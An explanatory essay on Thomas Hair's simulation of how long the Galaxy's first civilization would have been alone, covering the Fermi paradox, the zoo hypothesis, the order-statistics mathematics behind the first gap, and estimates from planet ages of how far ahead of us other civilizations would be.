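# Thomas Hair's inter-arrival time argument: how long the Galaxy's first civilization had it to itself

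## The question Hair asked and the puzzle behind it

Thomas Hair, a mathematician at Florida Gulf Coast University, asked how long the first civilization in the Milky Way had the Galaxy to itself before a second one appeared, supposing that the first was not us. In *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence* (2011), he simulated the waits between the earliest civilizations, or inter-arrival times, and found them comparable in length to geologic epochs on Earth. He wrote of possible head starts of ten million, a hundred million or half a billion years. He thought waits this long could answer the most damaging objection to the zoo hypothesis, an old explanation of why we see no sign of other civilizations.

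### A Galaxy that is quick to cross

The puzzle is the Fermi paradox, the tension between reasons to expect many civilizations in the Galaxy and the absence of any sign of them. The name is somewhat misleading. The physicist Enrico Fermi did ask "where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, but Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, concluded from the recollections of three people at the table that Fermi was doubting interstellar travel, not the existence of other civilizations. The argument now named after him took shape in 1975, in papers by Michael Hart and David Viewing. Both assumed that a civilization able to travel between the stars would colonize the Galaxy. Hart inferred that nobody else exists, while Viewing, on Gray's account, thought that others might well exist and that we should look for their probes as well as their signals.

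In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, Hart (1975) compared the time needed to spread across the Galaxy with the Galaxy's age, and this comparison is what matters for Hair. Hart imagined that we send expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, that each colony later sends out its own, and so on outwards. Ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, with no pause between trips, would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. Pauses as long as the voyages would roughly double that. Hart rounded up to two million years and compared this with the age of the Galaxy, about 10 billion years, or 5,000 such intervals. Anyone who thinks other civilizations exist but have not had time to get here must then believe that the first starfaring species took some 5,000 intervals to appear and that we appeared less than one interval later. Hart thought this too great a coincidence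 to take seriously.

The comparison holds even for slow ships. Prantzos (2013), in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox*, calculated that a colonization front would cover the Galaxy in 400,000 years at a tenth of the speed of light, 4 million at a hundredth and 40 million at a thousandth. Hair later modeled colonization with Andrew Hedman, limiting ships to one percent of the speed of light. In their model it took less than 50 million years, according to Centauri Dreams (2012), a blog on interstellar flight. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, gives the whole range as 1 to 100 million years, which is far shorter than the Earth's age of about 4.5 billion years.

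Hart's argument could fail in several ways. Prantzos mentions a few models with much longer colonization times, and Gray points out that the argument also assumes that interstellar travel is feasible, that the Earth is among the colonized worlds, and that the colonized state lasts for many millions or billions of years. Hair instead accepts that somebody could have crossed the Galaxy long ago and looks for a reason why they would have left us alone.

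### The zoo and the single dissenter

Ball (1973) supplied such a reason in *The Zoo Hypothesis*, suggesting that intelligent life may be almost everywhere and may have set us aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo. He went further in a passage that Nielsen (2015) quotes in *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*, calling deliberate avoidance the only way to make sense of the lack of contact. To explain the motive, Ball (1985), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, took up Kuiper and Morris's suggestion that full contact with a superior civilization would abort our own development, since a species that can look up the answers has nothing left to discover. Ball did not want to be a perpetual pupil, and he thought that keeping apart probably suited both sides.

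Two years after Ball's first paper, Hart objected to every explanation that relies on what extraterrestrials choose to do. Even if the inhabitants of some planet of Vega had no interest in visiting the Earth in 600,000 BC, their descendants might have become interested a thousand years later, or a thousand years after that. And if the Vegans never changed, the explanation would still have to account for why the inhabitants of Procyon, Sirius and Altair stayed at home. Hart noted that working 90% of the time is not good enough, because the explanation has to hold for every species at every stage of its history after it learns to travel.

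Later writers call this requirement uniformity of motive, meaning that every civilization able to reach us must keep to the same policy of non-contact. They usually credit Crawford (2000) with the blunt version, that just one civilization breaking the policy would end the silence. In that *Scientific American* article, Crawford argued from the speed of colonization that we may be alone.

The requirement becomes harder to meet as the number of civilizations grows. If each of n civilizations independently keeps the rule with probability p, the chance that all of them keep it, and so preserve the silence, is p^n. At p = 99%, that chance is 37% for 100 civilizations and about one in 23,000 for 1,000 civilizations.

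The number n should count decisions rather than civilizations, because a civilization can change its mind. One reader of Centauri Dreams supposed 20 settled stars near the Sun, with a new culture on each of them every century, over 100 million years. That makes 20 million cultures, all of which must respect the taboo. The same reader noted that for nearly all of that time there were no humans to protect, which the word "zoo" tends to hide. The rule therefore had to keep everyone off any planet that might one day produce intelligent life, which is much vaguer and harder to motivate than a rule against disturbing the natives.

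The zoo hypothesis is worth trying to save mostly because the alternatives look worse. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024), in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations down to the zoo hypothesis or nothing?*, reviewed the proposed solutions and found only two plausible. Either technological civilizations are extremely rare or absent in the Galaxy, or they are hiding from us. They were uneasy about the second option. In a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Can the 'Zoo Hypothesis' Be Saved?* (2024), they observe that the rules of the zoo may have had to stay in force since the first colonizing civilization appeared, which could mean billions of years.

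Amri Wandel has tried to shorten that time by proposing that visitors might care only about technological societies, in which case they would need to hide for a few thousand years at most, perhaps a few hundred. This drastically cuts the number of decisions, but it doesn't explain why no one settled here during the long stretch before there was a technological society to hide from.

### An inherited rule

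Hair revises a different part of the calculation, the assumption behind p^n that civilizations decide independently. That assumption fails if later civilizations take their policy from an earlier one.

Hair built on an idea of the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell, whose 1982 chapter "Pre-emption of the Galaxy by the First Advanced Civilization" reappears in the second edition of Zuckerman and Hart's *Extraterrestrials* (1995). Bracewell asked why no tree kangaroo had come down to the Australian savannah, taken to hunting in groups and founded a civilization. He argued that, whatever had held such animals back earlier, humans prevented them from doing so once they had spread. Humans could walk from Africa to California in far less time than intelligence would need to evolve independently in California, and wherever they arrived, they pre-empted the evolution of competitors.

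For the Galaxy, then, the relevant comparison is between the time it takes to migrate across it and the time it takes for intelligence to evolve. Bracewell reckoned that at moderate speeds we could reach the Galactic centre in much less than the 3.5 billion years it took for us to evolve on Earth. The first species to spread can therefore forestall all the others.

Bracewell developed this as the case in which we are alone. His chapter contains nothing about one civilization handing down rules to another, and his pre-empting species leaves no successors to inherit them. Hair keeps Bracewell's timing but has the first civilization hand down rules to later ones.

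In Hair's version, the first civilization is alone for an immense period. One of the head starts he considers is a hundred million years, more than twice the time a civilization needs to spread through the Galaxy in the model he built with Hedman. With a head start that long, the first civilization can reach the home of the second long before the second has evolved. If it leaves the place alone, the second civilization grows up in a Galaxy that already has a rule of non-interference, adopts the rule, and observes it towards the third. The thousand civilizations' choices are then no longer independent. If the rule were inherited perfectly, only the first choice would count, and the chance of universal compliance in the example above would rise from one in 23,000 back to 99%.

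Hair compares later civilizations to children. Everyone on Earth is born into existing family ties, customs, traditions and laws, and can do little to change them. The comparison works best while the older civilization is still around, because children learn customs from adults who are present and can enforce them, and even then they drop many of them.

But Hair does not want his argument to depend on the first civilization's survival. In passages that Centauri Dreams quotes, he allows that this civilization may be long gone, its policy surviving as a tradition, an "unbroken chain of taboo" against colonizing at others' expense. He also allows that the founder of the tradition need not have been the first civilization, only the first to spread its doctrine and control over a large volume of the Galaxy. Researchers call such lasting influence hegemony.

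This second concession makes the story easier to believe but the first wait less relevant to it. If the first four civilizations died out at home and the fifth set the rule, then the fifth one's advantage over the sixth matters instead of the wait between the first and the second.

Even a very long waiting time can't show that a taboo would last. The reader who mentioned the 20 million cultures thought it preposterous that a taboo could last 100 million years. Another reader replied that ancient Egypt kept a stable culture for three thousand years and that non-biological beings might do far better, but conceded that three thousand years is nothing next to ten million. Nobody has evidence about civilizations that old. Hair's simulation bears only on the opportunity to set a rule. In two replies, the astronomer Duncan Forgan has since disputed that this opportunity would extend to the whole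 Galaxy.

### Which lead?

It is easy to speak of the first civilization's "head start" without saying over whom. Call the date at which a civilization becomes technological, for instance able to receive interstellar radio signals, its arrival time, and count it from the Big Bang. Write T1 for the earliest arrival time in the Galaxy, T2 for the next, and t0 for the present, when we arrived. Three quantities then need separate names:

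- **The first gap** is T2 − T1, the time between the first civilization and the second.
- **The lead over us** is t0 − T1, the time between the first civilization and the present.
- **The average lead over us** is the mean of t0 − T over all the other civilizations that have arisen so far.

An invented example shows how much they can differ. Suppose four civilizations arrive 11,000, 11,200, 12,500 and 13,000 million years after the Big Bang, and we arrive at 13,800 million. The first gap is 200 million years, the first civilization's lead over us is 2,800 million, and the average lead is 1,875 million. If the second civilization instead arrives at 12,400 million, the first gap grows sevenfold to 1,400 million years, while the first civilization's lead over us stays the same and the average lead falls to 1,575 million.

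People usually mean the third quantity when they say that a typical civilization would be far older than ours. Ćirković uses calculations by the astronomer Charles Lineweaver, who found that the median Earth-like planet in the Galaxy is about 1.9 billion years older than the Earth, give or take 0.7 billion. If civilizations take about as long to develop elsewhere as ours did here, a lead on the order of billions of years would be ordinary. But the time between the two earliest civilizations depends on the extreme early end of the distribution, not on the typical planet.

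Hair's simulation estimates the inter-arrival times of early civilizations, which are the times between one arrival and the next. Neither of the two leads over us is an inter-arrival time. Hair used Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity from the results of many random draws. In each run, the computer draws a random arrival time for each civilization, sorts the times and records the gaps between the earliest few. It then averages each gap over all the runs.

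Popular summaries nevertheless tend to present the result as the first civilization's head start on humanity, and Hair's wording encourages this reading. In one passage on Centauri Dreams, he argues that the first civilization could reach the second one's solar system before the second evolved. A few sentences later, he shifts from the second civilization, whichever it may be, to humanity, concluding that either we are alone or someone has passed this way and deliberately left us alone.

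If we are not the first civilization, we are the second at the earliest, so in any one history of the Galaxy, the first civilization's lead over us must be at least as long as the gap between the first and second. But the actual lead could be shorter than the average first gap in a simulation. That average covers many possible histories, including some with unusually long gaps, and we live in only one, at a date we know.

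## How the simulation works and why the first gap is so long

Hair's model simulates only the dates when civilizations arise, not stars, planets or spacecraft. Each run assumes that N civilizations ever arise in the Galaxy and draws an arrival time for each from a normal distribution (bell curve) with a mean of 13,000 million years (Myr) after the Big Bang and a standard deviation, or spread, of σ. Hair did 100 runs for each choice of N and σ and averaged the first gaps.

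N includes civilizations that have not appeared yet. The present is about 13,800 Myr after the Big Bang, so with σ at 1,500 Myr, roughly 30% of the simulated arrivals lie in the future. The model also leaves out extinction. If the first civilization died out after ten thousand years, the first gap would be the same length, but the Galaxy would have no civilizations for most of it.

### The six runs

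Hair tried four values of N at the widest spread, then kept N at 10,000 and narrowed the spread twice.

| Civilizations (N) | Spread σ (Myr) | Published mean first gap (Myr) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,500 | 513.9 |
| 100 | 1,500 | 449.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 374.3 |
| 10,000 | 1,500 | 309.9 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 246.2 |
| 10,000 | 650 | 158.6 |

The number of civilizations matters surprisingly little. Multiplying it by a thousand shortens the average first gap by only 40%.

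Later gaps are far shorter. With 10,000 civilizations, Hair found a 100th gap of 2.94 Myr, a 1,000th of 0.78 Myr and a 5,000th of 0.19 Myr. His argument also depends on these short gaps, because they make the first civilization's position unusual. The 5,000th civilization arrives after thousands of others, and the next follows within a few hundred thousand years. Unlike the earliest few, it never gets a long quiet period in which to establish a rival custom.

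First gaps roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which short gaps are the most common and longer ones become steadily rarer. The standard deviation of such a distribution is about as large as its mean, so an average over only 100 runs can easily be off by 10%. For more precision, Forgan reran five of the six settings (all but N = 10) with 10,000 iterations each in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011). He found the same distribution of first gaps, with a maximum of about 2 billion years.

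Forgan also writes that, in Hair's model, the first civilization may be alone for "up to 300 Myr". That wording is misleading because figures of this size in Hair's paper are averages, and Forgan's own longest gap was more than six times as long.

The first gap is often much shorter than the average. With 10,000 civilizations and σ = 1,500, Hair's model implies that half of all possible histories have a first gap under about 260 Myr. In about one history in eight, the gap is under 50 Myr, the upper limit for colonizing the Galaxy in Hair and Hedman's model. With σ = 650, about a quarter of histories have a gap that short. So even if we grant all of Hair's inputs, the first civilization doesn't always have time to colonize the Galaxy before the second appears.

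### The same result without a simulation

We can calculate the average first gap directly. Write each arrival time as T = μ + σZ, where μ is the mean date and Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Sorting the T's puts them in the same order as sorting the Z's, so if Z1 and Z2 are the lowest and second-lowest draws, the first gap is

T2 − T1 = (μ + σZ2) − (μ + σZ1) = σ(Z2 − Z1).

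The mean date cancels, so Hair would have found the same first gaps if he had centred his arrivals on 50,000 Myr instead of 13,000. The mean first gap is σ × g(N), where g(N) is the average of Z2 − Z1 and depends only on N. Doubling σ therefore doubles the gap. Gwern's essay *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* uses the same scaling to avoid recalculating extremes for every normal distribution.

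Statisticians call the sorted values of a sample its order statistics, and *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives an integral for their expected values. For ten draws, the lowest averages −1.5388 and the second lowest −1.0014, so g(10) is the difference, 0.537.

There is also a formula for the gap itself. It appears in *does exceptionalism persist as sample size gets large* (2011), a discussion among mathematicians of how far the tallest person in a group should stand above the second tallest. The bell curve is symmetric, so the same formula works for the earliest arrivals:

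g(N) = ∫ N Φ(z) [1 − Φ(z)]^(N−1) dz

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a single draw falls below z, and the integral runs over all values of z. The expression inside the integral is the probability that exactly one of the N draws falls below z. If z is a date, this is the probability that exactly one civilization has arrived by then. Adding up this probability over all dates gives the average length of the first gap, the time between the first and second arrivals.

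For N = 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the formula gives 0.537, 0.359, 0.287 and 0.246.

One of these values is easy to check by hand. Suppose we delete one of 100 civilizations at random. There is a 1% chance that we delete the first, which moves the earliest date later by the length of the first gap. Otherwise the earliest date doesn't change. The average first gap must therefore be 100 times the average shift in the earliest date when we go from 100 civilizations to 99. In Gwern's table, the expected extreme is 2.50759 standard deviations from the mean for 100 draws and 2.50400 for 99. The difference is 0.00359, so the average first gap is 0.359 standard deviations.

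The statistician Karl Pearson published nearly the same number long before anyone applied it to civilizations. Francis Galton had asked how to divide prize money between the best and second-best competitors. In *Life of Francis Galton*, Pearson gives the average distance between them as 0.360 standard deviations in a field of 100, and the distance between second and third as 0.202.

As N grows, g(N) approaches 1/√(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. This falls so slowly that halving it requires raising N to the fourth power, for example from 10,000 civilizations to 10^16, which is far more than the number of stars in the Galaxy. So if arrival times follow a bell curve with a spread of 1,500 Myr, the average first gap is hundreds of millions of years for any number of civilizations the Galaxy could plausibly hold.

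### Where the published means fall short

For the two narrower spreads, the formula agrees well with the simulation. It gives 246 Myr for σ = 1,000 and 160 Myr for σ = 650, compared with Hair's 246.2 and 158.6.

At σ = 1,500, all four published means are lower than the formula's values, which are about 806, 539, 430 and 369 Myr for the four values of N in ascending order. The last three means are each between one and two standard errors too low. Chance could explain any one of these differences, though it is a little odd that all three means are low. Chance is not a plausible explanation for N = 10, where the published mean of 513.9 Myr is 292 Myr below the formula's value and the standard error of an average over 100 runs is only about 70 Myr.

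Hair does not explain the discrepancy. Forgan's rerun doesn't settle it, because he left out one setting, N = 10, and reports the shape of the distribution rather than its averages. His maximum of about 2 billion years also looks low, since about 25 runs in 10,000 should exceed it with 10,000 civilizations and σ = 1,500.

If the formula is right, Hair's model gives the first civilization more time alone than he reported, which doesn't weaken his point. The average first gap then ranges from 160 to about 800 Myr, instead of 160 to 510 Myr.

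### The slow start of a bell curve

Even 10,000 civilizations can leave a gap of several hundred million years between the earliest arrivals, because a bell curve rises very slowly at first. With σ = 1,500, the expected number of arrivals in the first 7,000 Myr after the Big Bang is 0.3. It reaches 1.2 by 7,500 Myr, about 4 by 8,000 and between 13 and 14 by 8,500. Only about one civilization is therefore expected to arrive between 7,000 and 7,500 Myr, compared with about 1,300 in the 500 Myr around the peak.

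The first gap is roughly the time the arrival rate would take to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) at the pace it is growing when the first civilization appears. On a bell curve, this time is the standard deviation, σ, divided by the number of standard deviations between that moment and the mean. The earliest of 10,000 arrivals comes on average 3.85 standard deviations before the mean. With σ at 1,500 Myr, the estimated gap is 1,500 / 3.85, or 390 Myr, close to the exact 369 Myr. If there are more civilizations, the first arrives earlier, when the rate is growing proportionally faster, so the gap is shorter. The change is small because even a large increase in the number of civilizations, N, moves the first arrival by only a fraction of a standard deviation.

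The next few gaps shrink in a regular way. The statistics blogger Xi'an explains in *maximal spacing around order statistics* that the gaps at the extreme end of a large normal sample behave like independent exponential waits with means in the proportion 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. So the second civilization would wait about half as long for the third as the first waited for the second. Pearson's figures for N = 100, 0.360 and 0.202, are already close to this ratio.

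With only ten civilizations, the shape of the bell curve explains much less of the first gap's length. The formula gives average gaps of about 806, 518, 420, 380 and 368 Myr from the first gap to the middle one, all of them long because there are so few arrivals. The first gap is only about twice as long as the middle one, compared with about a thousand times as long when there are 10,000 civilizations.

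### Models with a constant arrival rate

Other researchers have assumed that civilizations appear at a constant average rate, which makes the first gap no longer, on average, than later ones. *A Stochastic Process Approach of the Drake Equation Parameters* (Glade, Ballet and Bastien, 2011) treats arrivals as a Poisson process, the standard model for independent random events such as radioactive decays. If λ is the average number of arrivals per year, the wait for the next arrival follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/λ years, whether it is the second or the ten-thousandth.

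The value of λ comes from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the Galaxy by multiplying the rate of star formation by a series of fractions and an average lifetime. Frank Drake's 1961 values give λ = 0.001 and a mean wait of 1,000 years. More recent values give λ = 0.07 and a wait of 14 years.

Smith (2022), in *Communicating extraterrestrial intelligence (CETI) interaction models based on the Drake Equation*, writes the same mean gap as L/N. L is the average lifetime of a civilization, and N is the number that exist at one time, not the number that ever arise. If civilizations last 10,000 years and ten of them exist at any time, a new one must appear every 1,000 years on average to keep the number steady. Smith contrasts this steady state with Hair's interest in the first few arrivals.

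Lares, Funes and Gramajo (2020), in *Monte Carlo estimation of the probability of causal contacts between communicating civilisations*, also contrast their constant rate with the bell curve, which they attribute to Forgan. They assume that the process is already steady when their simulation begins and that the simulation ends before changes in the Galaxy could alter the rate. They present the constant rate as a working hypothesis that needs no detailed account of how life begins.

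The difference between 14 years and 300 million years is not mainly due to different assumptions about how common civilizations are. A rate of 0.07 per year over 10 billion years produces 700 million civilizations. Putting all 700 million into Hair's model with σ = 1,500 still gives an average first gap of about 240 Myr. Conversely, a constant-rate Galaxy with an average gap of 310 Myr would produce only about 32 civilizations in 10 billion years, whereas Hair gets a first gap of that length with 10,000.

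The two approaches are compatible if we apply them to different periods. *Spacings Around An Order Statistic* (Nagaraja, Bharath and Zhang, 2017) shows that the values surrounding a chosen member of a large sorted sample are spaced like arrivals in a constant-rate Poisson process. A constant rate therefore describes arrivals well around the 5,000th of Hair's 10,000 civilizations. With σ = 1,500, that rate is about 2.7 arrivals per Myr, or one every 0.38 Myr. Hair's figure of 0.19 Myr is half this, but of the same order. A constant rate doesn't fit the beginning, when the rate is still rising from near zero.

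### How much depends on the early tail

Hair's long first gap thus comes largely from the shape he chose for the earliest part of the distribution. If we keep his 10,000 civilizations and his standard deviation of 1,500 Myr, but scatter the arrivals evenly between a fixed start and end, the period is about 5,200 Myr long and the average first gap is 0.52 Myr, about 700 times shorter than under the bell curve. With ten civilizations, the same change only reduces the average from 806 to 472 Myr.

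A heavier tail would have the opposite effect. One answer in *does exceptionalism persist as sample size gets large* shows that if the distribution tails off exponentially, the expected gap at its end doesn't shrink as the sample grows. The bell curve lies between this case and the sharp edge.

Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, justifies the bell curve by the central limit theorem, under which the sum of many independent random quantities tends towards a normal distribution. If a civilization's arrival date is the sum of many separate delays, the dates should form a bell curve, and he adds that more detailed simulations support this. This is a decent reason to expect a bell shape around the middle, but the theorem guarantees much less about the far tails when the number of delays is modest. The first gap depends on the earliest one or two arrivals out of thousands,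 so a distribution that looks normal on a graph could still give the wrong first gap.

Some evidence suggests that this matters. In his 2011 paper, Forgan also analysed simulations that build a Galaxy of stars and planets from their known or expected statistical properties and then let life evolve on some of the planets. The arrival times come from these simulated histories rather than from a bell curve, although he considers the curve a reasonable approximation. With strict conditions for complex life, the gaps reached about 300 Myr. When he relaxed the conditions and the Galaxy became crowded, 60% of the inter-arrival times in his chart of first gaps were under 10 Myr. In Hair's model, only about 6% of first gaps would be that short, even with the narrowest spread and 10,000 civilizations.

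## How far ahead of us the first civilization would be

Unlike the average first gap, the first civilization's lead over us depends on whether civilizations arise early or late in the Galaxy's history, so we need actual dates to estimate it.

### When intelligence became possible

Hair dates the first Earth-like planets to 9.3 billion years ago. He allows 0.6 billion years for life to appear and another 3.7 billion for animals to move onto land, as on Earth. Intelligent land animals would then have been possible for about 5 billion years, starting roughly 8.7 billion years after the Big Bang by the 2011 estimate of the universe's age.

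Hair expects the arrival of civilizations to follow star formation because rocky planets form along with their stars. If each planet then needs about the same time to produce a technological species, the curve of arrivals has the same shape as the curve of planet formation, shifted more than four billion years later.

Hair takes his starting date from Lineweaver but misreads it. *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe* (Lineweaver 2001) combines the history of star formation with the slow build-up of the heavy elements that rocky planets need, and allows for giant planets that destroy Earth-like ones as they move close to their stars. Lineweaver found that 68% of Earth-like planets around Sun-like stars are between 3.3 and 9.3 billion years old, so roughly one in six should be older than 9.3 billion. His companion paper, *Cosmological Constraints on Terrestrial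 Planet Formation*, dates the first ones to about 2.4 billion years after the Big Bang. Adding Hair's biological delays to that date gives 6.7 billion years after the Big Bang, two billion years earlier than Hair's figure.

The biological delays are much less certain, because Earth is the only example. In *The Galactic Habitable Zone and the Age Distribution of Complex Life in the Milky Way*, Lineweaver, Fenner and Gibson (2004) assume that complex life takes 4 ± 1 billion years to evolve, an assumption they call highly speculative.

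Earth may not be typical. Livio (1999), in *How Rare Are Extraterrestrial Civilizations and When Did They Emerge?*, recounts Brandon Carter's 1983 argument. Evolution on Earth took nearly half the Sun's lifetime, which is an odd coincidence if the two durations are unrelated. It is less odd if evolution usually takes far longer than stars last. Observers would then exist only on the rare planets where evolution was unusually fast, and most of them would find that it had still taken much of their star's lifetime. If Carter is right, civilizations are extremely rare.

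Livio replied that the durations may be linked, because a star's ultraviolet light affects how quickly a planet builds up oxygen and an ozone layer. His formula, which he offers as an illustration and not a realistic model, gives about 4 billion years for land life to appear around the Sun and 1.5 billion around a star with 70% of the Sun's lifetime. If delays differ this much between stars, the earliest civilizations could be billions of years older than Earth's timetable suggests.

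### The lead in Hair's model

On average, the earliest of N arrivals comes m(N) standard deviations before the mean, where m(N) is 1.54 for ten civilizations and 3.85 for 10,000. The first civilization's average lead over us is therefore

t0 − μ + σ × m(N),

with t0 = 13,800 Myr for the present and μ = 13,000 Myr for Hair's mean date. The table applies this to his six settings. The figures are calculations from his inputs, not results he published, and the first gaps are the formula's values instead of his simulated means.

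| N | σ (Myr) | First arrival (Myr after the Big Bang) | Lead over us (Myr) | First gap (Myr) | Expected arrivals before 8,700 Myr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,500 | 10,690 | 3,110 | 806 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1,500 | 9,240 | 4,560 | 539 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 8,140 | 5,660 | 430 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1,500 | 7,220 | 6,580 | 369 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,150 | 4,650 | 246 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 650 | 10,500 | 3,300 | 160 | almost 0 |

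The first civilization's lead over us is 4 to 21 times as long as the gap between the first and second civilizations. Raising the number of civilizations from ten to 10,000 more than halves that gap but doubles the lead, because the first member of a larger sample arises earlier. With 10,000 civilizations and σ = 1,500, the first one arises about two billion years before the Sun.

Hair calls his mean date symbolic. That is fair for the gaps between civilizations, which don't depend on it, but not for the first civilization's lead over us. Moving the mean from 13,000 to 15,000 Myr shortens every lead in the table by two billion years.

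A later mean is quite plausible. The physicist S. Jay Olson, in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations and the cosmological expansion of life* (2015), assumed that civilizations appear on planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years old. His mean arrival date for the universe as a whole, including civilizations still to come, was 14,900 Myr, with a spread of 5,300 Myr.

### Dates that don't fit the bell curve

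The last column of the table tests whether Hair's inputs are consistent with each other. With 10,000 civilizations and σ = 1,500, about 21 arise before 8,700 Myr, when by his own reasoning there could be none. With σ = 1,000, the expected number is only 0.09. So the combination of his widest spread and his largest number of civilizations is inconsistent with his planet dates.

Lineweaver's date for the first planets nearly removes this conflict. If intelligence was possible from 6,700 Myr, we would expect only 0.13 civilizations to arise before then, even with the widest spread.

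But Lineweaver's planet ages also suggest the spread should be wider. The middle 68% of them span six billion years, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3,000 Myr, twice Hair's largest value. Differences in the speed of evolution would widen the spread further. If we put 3,000 Myr into Hair's model with 10,000 civilizations, the first arrives 1,400 Myr after the Big Bang, a billion years before any Earth-like planet existed.

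A bell curve centred on 13,000 Myr therefore can't match both the middle and the beginning of the distribution. Arrivals more likely started fairly abruptly, some four billion years after the first suitable planets formed, and then spread over a very long period. If there were many civilizations, the first would have arrived soon after the start, 5 to 7 billion years ago. An abrupt start would also make the gap between the first and second civilizations much shorter than Hair found, so a long lead over us is not evidence that this gap was long.

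### What planet ages suggest

Most estimates based on planets give the average civilization's lead over us, not the first civilization's. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, takes the average rocky planet to be about 7 billion years old. If technology takes as long to develop elsewhere as it did here, other civilizations have an average head start of 2.5 billion years.

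One of his sources, *Terrestrial planets across space and time* (2016), gives the mean age of planets in the nearby universe as 7 ± 1 billion years around roughly Sun-like stars and 8 ± 1 billion around red dwarfs. His other source, Lineweaver, gives a lower mean of 6.4 billion years.

These averages include planets younger than the Earth, which on the same assumption have no civilizations yet. If we approximate Lineweaver's ages with a bell curve and keep only the older planets, the average lead rises to about 3 billion years. Hair's settings are more conservative, putting the civilizations that have already arisen only 0.9 to 1.5 billion years ahead of us on average, depending on the spread.

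Lineweaver and colleagues found that the Milky Way's best conditions for complex life are 7 to 9 kpc from the centre, around stars that formed between 8 and 4 billion years ago. They calculated that the threat from exploding stars in the inner disk was once 20 times what the Earth has faced, while the outer Galaxy lacked heavy elements. The stars suited to complex life are on average about a billion years older than the Sun, and about 75% of them are older than it.

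Legassick's 2015 student thesis at the University of Exeter, *The Age Distribution of Potential Intelligent Life in the Milky Way*, found a wider zone containing stars up to 11 billion years old. About 77% of the potentially habitable systems in that zone are older than the Sun, by an average of 3.13 billion years. This average seems to cover only the older systems, so the two results differ less than they appear to.

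The assumed pace of evolution matters a great deal. When Lineweaver and colleagues dropped the requirement of about four billion years for evolution and considered stars that might host any life at all, the share older than the Sun fell from 75% to 30%.

Star formation in the Galaxy's older, thicker disk peaked 9.8 billion years ago, according to work by Fantin and colleagues that Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Choices* (2026) summarizes. With Hair's delays, civilizations there would have arisen most often 5.5 billion years ago. But Lineweaver and colleagues doubt that this disk had enough heavy elements for many rocky planets.

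Livio used carbon production by ageing stars as a guide and concluded that civilizations most likely emerge once the universe is more than about 10 billion years old. Leads of more than four billion years would then be unusual. All these estimates allow typical leads of a billion years or more, but they all rely on Earth's timetable.

### Gamma-ray bursts as a reset

The leads would be much shorter if something had held back intelligence everywhere until recently. Annis (1999), in *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence*, suggested that gamma-ray bursts, enormous flashes of radiation that last about ten seconds, might have done this. From the roughly 300 bursts a year in the observable universe, he estimated an average of one per galaxy every 3 million years. He assumed that the rate has fallen steeply, to about one every 220 million years today.

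Annis then supposed that each burst kills most land life throughout its galaxy. He estimated that evolution needs about 200 million years on land to produce intelligence, so for most of the Galaxy's history the next burst came too soon. The intervals between bursts have only recently become long enough, so civilizations should now be appearing all over the Galaxy at about the same time.

Such a reset would justify a narrow spread, perhaps narrower than any Hair tried, but it would not help his argument. With σ at 200 Myr and 10,000 civilizations, the first gap averages 49 Myr, about the time a civilization would need to colonize the Galaxy.

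The weakest point is the assumption that the bursts are lethal, which Annis makes openly. He suggests that they could destroy the ozone layer and expose the surface to ultraviolet light, but he doesn't show that this would kill land life across a whole galaxy.

Even if he is right about that, bursts occur at random, so some quiet intervals would have been much longer than average. On his figures, the Galaxy should have had three or four quiet intervals of at least 200 million years that began more than a billion years ago, about two of which began more than two billion years ago. If suitable planets already had land life, a civilization could still have arisen long before us.

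Olson included bursts in one version of his model, with each one setting evolution back by 200 million years. The mean arrival date moved from 14,900 to 15,600 Myr, and the spread rose only from 5,300 to 5,500 Myr. This suggests that bursts delay civilizations only slightly. The result is weaker evidence against synchronization, because his figures average over many galaxies and bunching within any one of them would not show up.

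### Does a long lead sharpen the paradox?

A civilization with a three-billion-year lead could colonize the Galaxy 60 times over, even at the pace of Hair and Hedman's model, so lack of time is a very poor explanation for the absence of visitors. Hair, like Crawford and Schulze-Makuch, is left with two explanations: either there are no other civilizations, or they deliberately leave us alone.

But the long lead makes the second possibility harder to believe. In four of Hair's six settings, the first civilization is about as old as the Earth or older, so a rule it set would have had to protect the Earth for the planet's entire history.

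Crawford now leans towards civilizations being very rare, because he doubts that many of them would all keep the same rule. As a test, he suggests searching lunar soil for tiny fragments of artificial materials. A spacefaring civilization would produce a great deal of debris, and starlight would push the smallest specks into interstellar space. Even a civilization hiding from us might be unable to keep them out of the Solar System. The longer other civilizations have been active, the more fragments there should be to find.

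Several replies avoid both of Hair's outcomes or change how likely they are. One is that civilizations don't last. In *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) suppose that the Galaxy has a million habitable planets and that each produces one technological civilization within a five-billion-year period. A new one then appears every 5,000 years on average. If we are the only one now, the typical lifetime can't be much more than 5,000 years. If two exist at once, they would need to last about 100,000 years to find each other. Rahvar and Rouhani stress that these are limits inferred from the lack of detected civilizations, not predictions.

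This reply depends on there being very few exceptions. If lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with an average of 5,000 years, the expected number of survivors after 100,000 years is 0.002 out of a million civilizations. If the average is 10,000 years, it is 45. Underestimating the average lifetime by a factor of two would therefore bring back the problem of the single dissenter.

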